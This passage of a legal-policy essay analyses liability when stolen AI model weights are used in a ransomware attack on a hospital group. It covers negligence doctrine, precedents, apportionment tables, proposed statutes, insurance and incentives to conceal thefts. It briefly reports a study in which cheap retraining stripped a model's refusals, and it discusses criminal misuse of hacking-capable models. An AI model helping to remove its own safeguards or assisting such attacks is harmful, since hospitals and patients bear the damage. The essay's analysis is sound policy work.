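Suppose that switching off the second approval raised the yearly chance of a theft followed by a $500 million attack from 0.5% to 2%. Keeping the second approval would have prevented an expected loss of $7.5 million a year, while paying someone to approve copies might cost $200,000. Nobody could know these percentages accurately, but the developer would still lose on this test if the increase in risk were only a tenth as large.

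Cooke's reasoning was similar but used no numbers. The school could have prevented terrible injuries with a locked cabinet, which its own safety rules required. The developer also broke its own rule, and its security team's memo makes the decision look worse.

The victim's case can be even easier to prove if the company broke a safety law. In many states, the violation automatically counts as carelessness (*negligence per se*) if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In California, courts presume that the company was careless, but the company can try to rebut this.

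The hospital group would point to SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published rules. The developer would answer that the law is aimed at catastrophes and that the attack on the hospitals was too small to count as one. Even if the court agreed with the developer, the group could use the broken rule as ordinary evidence of carelessness, as the boy's lawyers did in *Kush*.

The lawsuits over Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical bills, show that a victim's legal claim can depend on whom a law protects. A ransomware attack shut down the company's claims processing in February 2024. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) let medical providers pursue ordinary negligence claims against the company. But according to Garfunkel Wild's *Change Healthcare Class Action Advances*, the court dismissed their claims of negligence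 per se, which relied on the federal health-privacy law and the Federal Trade Commission Act.

Patients' negligence per se claims survived, according to MLex's *Change Healthcare data breach claims narrowed, not eliminated, by US judge* (2025). Privacy laws protect patients more obviously than they protect a clinic waiting for payment, which may explain the difference.

### Whether the crimes break the link

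The developer would next argue that the theft and the attack were superseding causes. Under section 448 of the second Restatement, a crime is normally a superseding cause unless the careless party should have realized it was giving someone the opportunity to commit it. Under section 449, a crime also does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made that crime likely.

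Cooke relied on both sections in *Kush*. Because the board had a duty to lock up the chemicals to keep children from taking them, it could not escape liability on the ground that children had taken them. The same reasoning fits a restricted model well, since the main reason to guard the weights is that someone might steal them and use them for hacking.

Two cases about explosives came out differently. In December 1973, four young men broke into a storage building near Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Justice Matthews held for the Alaska Supreme Court that the thieves' act was not a superseding cause. The companies knew of at least six earlier break-ins, and an explosion was exactly the danger that storing explosives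 created.

In February 1975 a bomb killed Charles Bridges's 12-year-old son at their home in Indiana and injured Bridges and another son. About three weeks earlier, Kentucky Stone had reported the theft of about 40 sticks of dynamite from a plant roughly 100 miles away. The courts assumed that the company had stored the dynamite carelessly. But in *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), Justice Hunter held for Indiana's Supreme Court that the theft, the journey, the preparation and the bombing together were a superseding cause, which meant the company was not liable.

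| | *Kush* | *Yukon* | *Bridges* | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the thieves took or used | Laboratory chemicals | Stored explosives | Dynamite | Weights |
| Where the harm happened | At the school | At the store and nearby | About 100 miles away | Possibly thousands of miles away |
| Time between theft and harm | Apparently very short | None | About three weeks | Two months |
| What the owner knew or did | Broke its own safety rules | Knew of six break-ins | Reported the theft promptly | Broke its own rules, then reported the theft promptly |
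| Superseding cause? | No | No | Yes | Undecided |

The hospital group has the better argument on principle, but *Bridges* is the closest case on the facts, because it is the only one in which someone carried the stolen property away and used it on a distant victim weeks later. Distance should matter less for a model, because a thief can use it to attack a hospital anywhere from the day it is copied. The delay is harder to dismiss, since it gave the police about seven weeks to act.

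Hunter also expressly limited his decision to the facts of the case, and not every judge agreed with it. Presiding Judge Young had earlier written the opinion in which Indiana's court of appeals reversed the judgment for the company. Justice DeBruler, dissenting in the Supreme Court, also wanted a trial. He compared the company to a seller who illegally supplies alcohol to someone who then drives, and thought stolen dynamite was more likely to endanger others.

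Prompt reporting helped Kentucky Stone in *Bridges*, so the case gives a developer a good reason to report stolen weights even where no state law requires it. If the developer in the invented case had not reported the theft until May, it would have lost one of its best arguments, and the hospitals would have had no chance to prepare.

The hospital group would not have to prove carelessness if a court applied strict liability. Matthews held that anyone who stores explosives must pay for an explosion, however careful they were. Hunter rejected that automatic rule for storage and preferred to weigh factors such as the size of the danger, whether reasonable care could remove it and how useful the activity was. A court might find that a hacking model is dangerous and uncommon, but also that better security would remove much of the danger and that the model is useful to defenders. Without a new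 law, most courts would probably treat this as a negligence case.

### Proving that the stolen model did it

The hospital group must also persuade the jury that, more likely than not, its loss would not have happened *but for* the developer's carelessness (Robertson, 2009). It therefore has to show that a second approval would have stopped the employee, that the gang used the stolen model, and that the gang could not have done the same damage without it.

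In *Bridges*, a government chemist compared residue from the bombing with explosives stored at the plant and found that they matched physically and chemically. For a stolen model, the best evidence would be a seized server containing the weights. A digital fingerprint could show that the file was identical to the developer's copy, but not that the gang had used it on the hospitals. To show that, investigators would need the instructions the gang gave the model and the answers it produced.

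If they had those records, they could test which model wrote the answers. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. Suppose the stolen model typically gives the gang's recorded tokens a probability of 50%, and the best-matching rival gives them 40%. Each token then favours the stolen model by a factor of 1.25, and 100 tokens together favour it by a factor of about five billion.

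The test would be less reliable if the gang had retrained the model or edited its answers. It also covers only the models that investigators think to include. The developer would have to provide its own copy for a test that might cost it $500 million, though a court could order it to do so. The developer's usage records could then help rule out that the gang had used an ordinary customer's account.

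The developer's strongest defence may be that another model would have served the gang just as well. In *Talbott v. Csakany* (1988), a California appeals court considered a claim against someone who had given a car to a bad driver. Goldberg and Zipursky note that the claim failed because nobody had shown that the driver had no other way to get a car. A developer in California would cite that case. Anthropic similarly argued in June that weaker models could find the flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers.

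Cars are easy to replace, though, and the developer restricted this model because it could do things that others could not. Telling the jury that the model was ordinary would contradict what the developer had told its customers. The attack also came two months after the theft, which is less than AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for free models. The defence would be much more convincing if the gang had waited a year.

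The law makes an exception to the but-for test when two causes are each enough to do the damage. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, both count as causes. The exception would not help the hospital group, because nobody used the free model to attack it.

A jury that is fairly confident about each step can still doubt the whole chain. If it is 80% likely that the gang used the stolen model and 60% likely that a free one would have failed, the chance of both is 48%, assuming the two are independent. Jurors rarely do this calculation, but the developer's lawyers could show it to them. It is also possible that a free model would have shut down only some of the hospitals. If that smaller attack would have cost $120 million, the developer could argue that its carelessness caused only the other $380 million.

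### The bar on purely financial loss

Courts usually don't award compensation in negligence for *purely financial loss*, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to its property. This rule could defeat the hospital group's whole claim, but it doesn't apply to the injured patients.

After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of people moved out of their homes and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company, but California's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that they could not recover those losses by suing for negligence. Justice Cuéllar wrote in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* that if such claims were allowed, courts could not work out where to draw the line. If a shop could claim for lost customers, its suppliers and their employees could presumably claim as well.

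California makes an exception where a transaction creates a special relationship between the two parties. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, even though the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The developer and the hospital group have no such relationship.

The hospital group would reply that it was the gang's target, so allowing its claim would not mean allowing claims from everyone else who lost money. It would also argue that the gang had damaged its property. If a court accepted this, the group could probably claim its lost income as well as the cost of rebuilding, because the lost income would result from the damage.

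Courts disagree about whether scrambled files count as physical damage. The clearest rulings come from insurance disputes over ransomware attacks. A federal court in Maryland ruled for a business whose data and software had become unusable (*National Ink & Stitch v. State Auto*, 2020), while Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that software cannot suffer physical damage (*EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance*, 2022). A court's answer to this question alone could reduce the hospital group's claim from $500 million to nothing.

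The Change Healthcare ruling is encouraging for the hospital group because the medical providers in that case complained largely about money that had stopped arriving. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Stuck With Provider, Patient Suits Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the judge let their claims under Minnesota law continue. But he ruled only that the claims could go ahead. Many of the clinics had also relied on the company to process their bills, while the hospital group had never relied on the developer for anything.

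### Dividing $500 million

Suppose the hospital group overcomes all of these objections. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the gang, 15% to the contractor, 20% to the developer and 5% to the hospital group. To keep the sums simple, the gang's share includes the employee's, and neither pays anything.

Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The contractor pays $75 million and the developer $100 million, so the hospital group receives $175 million and bears the other $325 million. Under joint and several liability, the group can collect $475 million from the developer, which is everything except the group's own 5% share. The developer can then ask the contractor to contribute. If the two divide the gang's $300 million share in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays about $271 million in total and the contractor about $204 million.

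| Rule | Contractor pays | Developer pays | Hospital group bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only, with the gang counted | $75 million | $100 million | $325 million |
| Several-only, with the gang left out | $187.5 million | $250 million | $62.5 million |
| Joint and several | $204 million | $271 million | $25 million |
| Joint and several, with the contractor's liability to the developer capped at $10 million | $10 million | $465 million | $25 million |

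The second row applies if the jury may not assign fault to criminals and so divides all of it among the other three parties. If it keeps their shares in the same proportion, the contractor gets 37.5%, the developer 50% and the hospital group 12.5%. Excluding the gang raises the hospital group's compensation from $175 million to $437.5 million, almost as much as it would get under joint and several liability.

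Arizona, Colorado, Texas and Utah let juries assign fault to criminals and generally limit a defendant like this developer to its own share, which gives the result in the first row. California and New York also let juries assign fault to criminals, but keep joint and several liability for economic losses such as lost income, which gives the result in the third row. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury gave 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. The bar still had to pay 95% of the customer's economic losses.

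Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant shift fault to a criminal whose act the defendant should have guarded against. A hospital group in those states would do about as well as in the second or third row. These lists are incomplete, and the rules have exceptions. The parties would also argue about which state's law applies, because the developer, the contractor and the hospitals may be in different states.

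Because the hospital group's loss is financial, California's rules make it less likely to win against the developer, but would help it collect if it did win.

The $10 million cap in the last row comes from the developer's contract with the contractor. It does not bind the hospital group, which never signed that contract. The table assumes that the group collects everything from the developer, which can then recover only $10 million from the contractor. The cap therefore costs the developer about $194 million.

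A cap in the hospital group's own contract would be worse for the group. If the group had been one of the developer's customers and had agreed to a $5 million limit on all claims, it would receive $80 million instead of $175 million under several-only liability. The group would probably argue that the cap does not apply to *gross negligence*, meaning extreme carelessness.

Delta Air Lines is making a similar argument against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 led to thousands of cancelled flights. Delta put its loss at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta continue with a claim for gross negligence.

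Most such cases settle, and the amount depends on both the chance of winning and the rule for dividing the loss. Suppose the hospital group has a 60% chance of proving a duty of care, 80% of proving carelessness, 50% of proving causation and 50% of avoiding the bar on financial loss. Its chance of winning on all four is 12%. The developer would then lose an average of $12 million under several-only liability, or $57 million if it might have to pay the full $475 million. On these odds, a hospital group that had lost $500 million might reasonably settle for $50 million.

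### If the thief is a foreign state

Now suppose a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights from the contractor and shut down the hospitals itself. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, with a few exceptions. As in the Ethiopian spyware case, the exception for ordinary wrongs would not apply if the agency's hackers worked from abroad.

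Another exception covers commercial activity, but government hacking does not usually qualify. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Qatar had hacked an American businessman's emails, because neither exception applied.

The Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016 offers a narrower possibility, removing a state's immunity for some injuries, deaths and property damage in the United States caused by international terrorism, even if the state acted abroad. The patients and the hospital group would have to show that the attack was dangerous to human life and meant to intimidate or coerce people or a government. An attack designed to frighten the public might qualify, but one aimed at stealing medical records probably would not. The law also excludes acts of war. Even a plaintiff who won would have great difficulty seizing the state's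 property.

Losing the claim against the thief changes little, since the gang wasn't going to pay either. The claim against the developer is affected more. Reasonable care does not require a company to stop every operation by a powerful state, and the developer could argue that the agency would have got the weights even with a second approval. The developer would have a good argument if the agency had used an unknown flaw to break into the contractor's machines, but a poor one if the agency had bribed the same employee. The hospital group's own insurance might not help either, because cyber policies now often exclude state-backed attacks.

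### If the victims are in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if nobody proves they were careless. It covers software, including AI models, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier in 2026 would fall under the 1985 directive, unless a later version counted as a new product.

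Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A German hospital group would therefore get nothing under it for lost income or ruined computers, but a patient whose stroke was made worse by the shutdown could claim.

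Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes that patient on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the injury, and it can't limit its liability to the patient by contract. If two manufacturers are liable, the patient may collect the full amount from either. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

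The developer would still have a strong defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it did not place on the market. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice said that the equivalent defence in the old directive was mainly for cases where someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. A theft of model weights closely fits that description.

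The patient could reply that the developer had already supplied the same model to selected European customers. But the developer had never supplied the gang's copy to anyone in Europe as a product. The model is also hard to call defective, because it worked as designed and the fault lay in how the developer guarded it.

The patient would have a much stronger claim against the maker of the remote-login program, which did place its product on the market. A hacker's use of the flaw would not reduce the maker's liability. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The patient would answer that a model capable of finding it already existed. The strength of that answer may depend on whether the maker could have got access to the restricted model, a question no court appears to have considered. A maker that had turned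 down a place in a programme like Project Glasswing would have a weaker defence than one that was never offered a place.

The hospital group itself would have to sue under national law. French law allows compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but German law generally does not, so a German group would again have to argue that the gang had damaged its property.

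## Proposals to change who pays

In the invented case, a hospital group that had lost $500 million had about a 12% chance of winning at trial. Researchers, law professors and legislators have proposed rules that would remove some of the obstacles it faced. Most had in mind a model that its developer releases or loses control of, so several of the rules work differently when a thief has the weights.

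### Liability above a threshold

The proposal that deals most directly with theft comes from a biosecurity study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had 17 people pose as bioterrorists and question two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the second, retrained for about $200, almost always tried to help. The researchers did not test how far the participants would have got with a search engine alone, so the study is better evidence that safeguards are cheap to remove than that the model added much capability.

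Gopal and colleagues concluded that a developer that releases its model's weights, or fails to keep them secure, should be liable for damage above a set threshold, whoever causes it. The rule covers accidental leaks and thefts by both insiders and outsiders. The detailed version lists both kinds of theft without requiring that the developer was careless, though "fails to keep them secure" might suggest that requirement.

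The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known. A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability has already supplied that evidence.

The paper leaves the threshold to lawmakers, who could set it in deaths, money or both. If they used the $1 billion figure from California's SB 53, the hospital group would get nothing. For an attack as costly as NotPetya, at $10 billion, the developer would pay $9 billion if it owed only the excess over the threshold, or the full $10 billion if it owed everything. The paper doesn't make clear which applies.

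It also matters whether attacks made with the same stolen copy count together toward the threshold. A pandemic is one disaster, but a hacking model is more likely to cause hundreds of separate losses, each far below the threshold. If each attack counted separately, the rule would not apply to most of the damage.

Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability and would face severe criminal penalties if they didn't. Premiums would rise with the model's capabilities, which would give developers a reason to hire good outside testers. Lawmakers could cap the liability.

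The rule would be much harder on developers that publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights private would pay only if someone stole them, while one that publishes them would be liable for every later user. If no insurer would accept that risk, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on publishing. Gopal and colleagues would probably accept this for the most dangerous models, and they expect harmless ones to cost little or nothing to insure. But an American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that publishes weights from China, and attackers who use Artex already seem to prefer Chinese models. The case for the rule is stronger for stolen restricted models, because attackers can't yet get the same ability for free.

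### Charging in advance for a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the problem that a developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. A company worth $400 billion loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $400 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. Ordinary liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster, and no insurer could cover the remaining $600 billion.

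In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making defendants pay for this uninsurable risk in smaller cases. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, when a precaution against the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the larger one. He would also apply strict liability to training and deploying the most advanced systems, and require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

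Suppose each theft of a certain model carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $400 billion of the damage. The unpaid $600 billion, multiplied by 1%, is $6 billion of expected damage per theft. If half of these thefts led to a smaller attack and a successful lawsuit against the developer, each award would need to include $12 billion in punitive damages to make the developer pay for the whole risk.

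For the hospital group, the formula requires 24 times its loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. An award of nine times the loss would be $4.5 billion, less than 40% of what the formula requires.

Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court said the potential harm it had considered in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, whereas Weil's formula covers potential harm to everyone. Congress could avoid this problem by putting the charge in a tax or an insurance premium instead, but someone would then have to estimate the 1% in advance.

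Theft creates two further problems. The formula works only if victims of earlier, smaller attacks win lawsuits, but if an intelligence agency steals a model, there may be no such case. Section 522 of the second Restatement makes a strictly liable company pay even when a third person's innocent, careless or reckless act causes the harm, but it does not mention deliberate crimes. Alaska's Supreme Court held the explosives companies liable despite the thieves' crime, though courts in other states might not.

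### Treating advanced AI like blasting

Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, proposed a simpler form of strict liability in late July 2026, while details of the attack on Hugging Face were still coming out. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced models to dynamite and nuclear waste, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it would be jointly and severally liable for any harm. Judges would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires. He mentions no cap on this liability.

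This rule fits the July attack well, because OpenAI was both host and user. It also fits a stolen login, because the developer or its partner still runs the model. But if the weights are stolen, the gang is the user and may also be the host, while the developer is neither. If the gang rented its machines, the rule might make an unsuspecting cloud company pay for the whole attack. To cover stolen weights, a legislature would have to make the developer that lost them liable too.

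Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to physical harm. An injured patient would therefore have a better claim than the hospital group. He thinks courts could extend it, particularly where a cyberattack has physical effects, and suggests that state legislatures could act.

Another difficulty is that the third Restatement excludes activities in common use from strict liability. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but a model available to 200 organizations is not in common use. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for restricted models than for advanced AI in general.

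A developer could object that strict liability would subsidize hospitals with poor security, because they could neglect their computers and make the developer pay for the damage. In most states, though, a victim's own fault can reduce compensation even under strict liability. The hospital group with the obsolete server would still bear its 5% share of the loss. It would also have good reason to install updates, because a lawsuit takes years and may bring in nothing.

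### The bills in Congress

On 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as wanting strict liability too, but the bill he announced the next day bases liability on fault.

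That bill is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley wrote with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either one.

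The developer of a restricted model could hardly deny knowing that it can hack, but the meaning of "safeguards" is less clear. If the word covers only refusals and filters that stop the agent from hacking, a developer could comply and still store the weights carelessly. The bill could help the hospital group a great deal if safeguards also include protecting the weights from a thief who would remove those refusals. If the new claim uses the existing act's definition of loss, the group could recover its rebuilding costs and lost income without having to show physical damage to its property.

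Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) appeared.

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the hearing to promote another bill that he and Hawley sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers, including a foreign adversary turning one into a weapon. Better testing might prevent some harm or give plaintiffs useful evidence, but it alone would not change who pays.

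Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) quotes a standard of reasonable care, under which the developer's failure must also be a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. A developer could therefore still argue that the thief's crime broke the link between its own failure and the harm.

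The other is the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A hospital attacked with a stolen model is a third party, but how much the act would help it depends on whether the final text covers models the developer no longer controls.

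Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China. A developer that pays for every accident may well move more slowly than a Chinese competitor that doesn't. But if a Chinese agency steals the developer's model, the competitor also benefits from the developer's faster progress, so there is a national-security argument for making developers pay for poor security. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

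### Audits as a defence

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, is about independent checks on AI developers. Drafts from 2025 would have shielded a developer that passed these checks from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. That protection was contentious, and it is unsafe to assume that an audited developer now has any special defence in court.

If certification were a complete defence, the injured patients would have no claim against a certified developer, even if an employee had switched off a security check the day after the audit. If it created only a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, the patients could win by proving that this had happened. Without either protection, the developer could still show the jury its audit. That would help its case somewhat if the auditor had examined who could copy the model's weights, but very little if the auditor had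 only tested the model's answers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say audits should cover the theft of models as well as their behaviour. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks and should expire when the facts behind them change. They also recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided it leaves no gap in liability. This is much safer for victims than protecting the audited company from victims' claims.

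### The nuclear model

Several proposals refer to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs payment after American nuclear accidents. After a serious enough release of radiation, the operator can't defend itself by saying that it took care, that the victim was careless or that a third person's unforeseeable act was to blame. Under the international treaties that many other countries follow, victims can generally sue only the operator. This rule, called *channelling*, means they don't have to find out which supplier made the faulty part.

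Each American nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to review any larger loss and decide how to compensate the victims.

The no-fault part of the Price-Anderson Act has never been used. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but regulators did not classify the accident as serious enough to trigger the no-fault part. The insurance system has only a small record of paying claims, and it has never had to cover a catastrophe.

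Parts of nuclear liability law suit stolen AI models very well. Only a few companies make the models, those companies control the security, and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability keeps the operator responsible for stolen nuclear material, but victims lose their claims no later than 20 years after the theft. A much shorter period would make sense for a hacking model, since free models may match it within a year.

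Channelling would also stop developers from passing the loss to others by contract. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms wouldn't bind the hospital group, but they might let the provider recover what it paid the group from a small partner whose login a thief used.

The main weakness is the difficulty of tracing the source. Investigators can measure radiation and usually know which plant it came from. After a cyberattack, they may not know whether the attacker used a restricted model. A fund paid for by all the developers would partly help, because victims would not need to prove whose model it was. They would still have to prove that the damage would not have happened without a stolen model. If the fund dropped that requirement, it would insure against cybercrime in general.

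An AI fund would also have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one. About 95 reactors contribute to the American nuclear fund, while five AI developers would have to put in $3.2 billion each to reach the same total. They could probably raise the money, but a careful developer would be paying for damage done with a model stolen from a careless competitor. The careless company should therefore contribute more, which would require someone to trace the stolen model to its developer.

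The cap is contentious because taxpayers or victims bear any losses above it. Its defenders can reply that a bankrupt developer wouldn't pay the excess either, and that $16 billion in a fund is worth more to victims than an unlimited claim against a company with no assets. This is a good reason to have a fund, but a weaker one for capping the liability of a company that could pay more.

The table applies each rule to the hospital group's $500 million loss, assuming the group can prove that the gang used the stolen model and that a free model would have failed.

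| Rule | What the developer would owe | What could still go wrong for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold liability, set at $1 billion | Nothing | The loss is too small unless other attacks with the same copy count |
| Weil's strict liability | The loss less the group's share of fault, plus punitive damages | The theft or the bar on purely financial loss could still defeat the claim |
| Porcaro's host-and-user rule | Probably nothing | The developer neither hosted nor used the stolen copy |
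| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possibly most or all of the loss | "Safeguards" may not include protecting the weights |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly most of the loss | The thief's crime may break the causal link |
| A fund on the nuclear model | The loss, from the common fund | The law might cover injuries and property but not lost income |

### Whether anyone would insure it

The proposals by Gopal and colleagues and by Weil, like the nuclear model, rely on insurance, but some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business liability policy, which rules out claims based on almost any use or development of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had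 no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for a stolen model. Insurers can choose whether to add this exclusion, so some developers and customers will still have cover.

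Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests quickly, whichever way they decide. They also want governments to require the leading developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks, which would at least reveal who has insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is less than the hospital group's loss. One person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower.

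Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Experts on a Washington panel said that AI changes too quickly for its risks to be priced easily and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). An insurer can cover 1,000 houses because they rarely burn on the same day. If someone uses one stolen model to attack 1,000 customers in a week, the insurer has to pay them all at once. State-backed attacks could also lead to disputes over war exclusions, like the one Merck had with its insurers.

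After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which required insurers to offer the coverage and promised that the government would share very large losses. A similar law for AI could make compulsory insurance workable. It should leave developers with a large first share of any loss, because otherwise they would lose much of their reason to protect the weights.

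### Liability and secret thefts

Stricter liability could also make developers less willing to admit a theft. Suppose a developer would owe $500 million if investigators connected its stolen model to an attack. They have a 90% chance of making that connection if the developer reports the theft and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Reporting the theft therefore raises the developer's expected bill from $150 million to $450 million.

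A legislature could remove that incentive by tripling the liability of a developer that hid the theft, which would make the expected cost $450 million either way. It could also cap liability only for developers that report promptly. *Bridges*, the stolen-dynamite case, already gives a developer some reason to report. Insurance would help too, since most policies require the customer to report a possible claim, and a customer that reports late can lose its cover.

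None of these incentives works on a developer that doesn't know about the theft. If hiding a theft tripled the bill, a developer might even prefer not to look hard for one. The higher bill should therefore also apply to a developer that failed to keep or check the records that would have revealed the theft.
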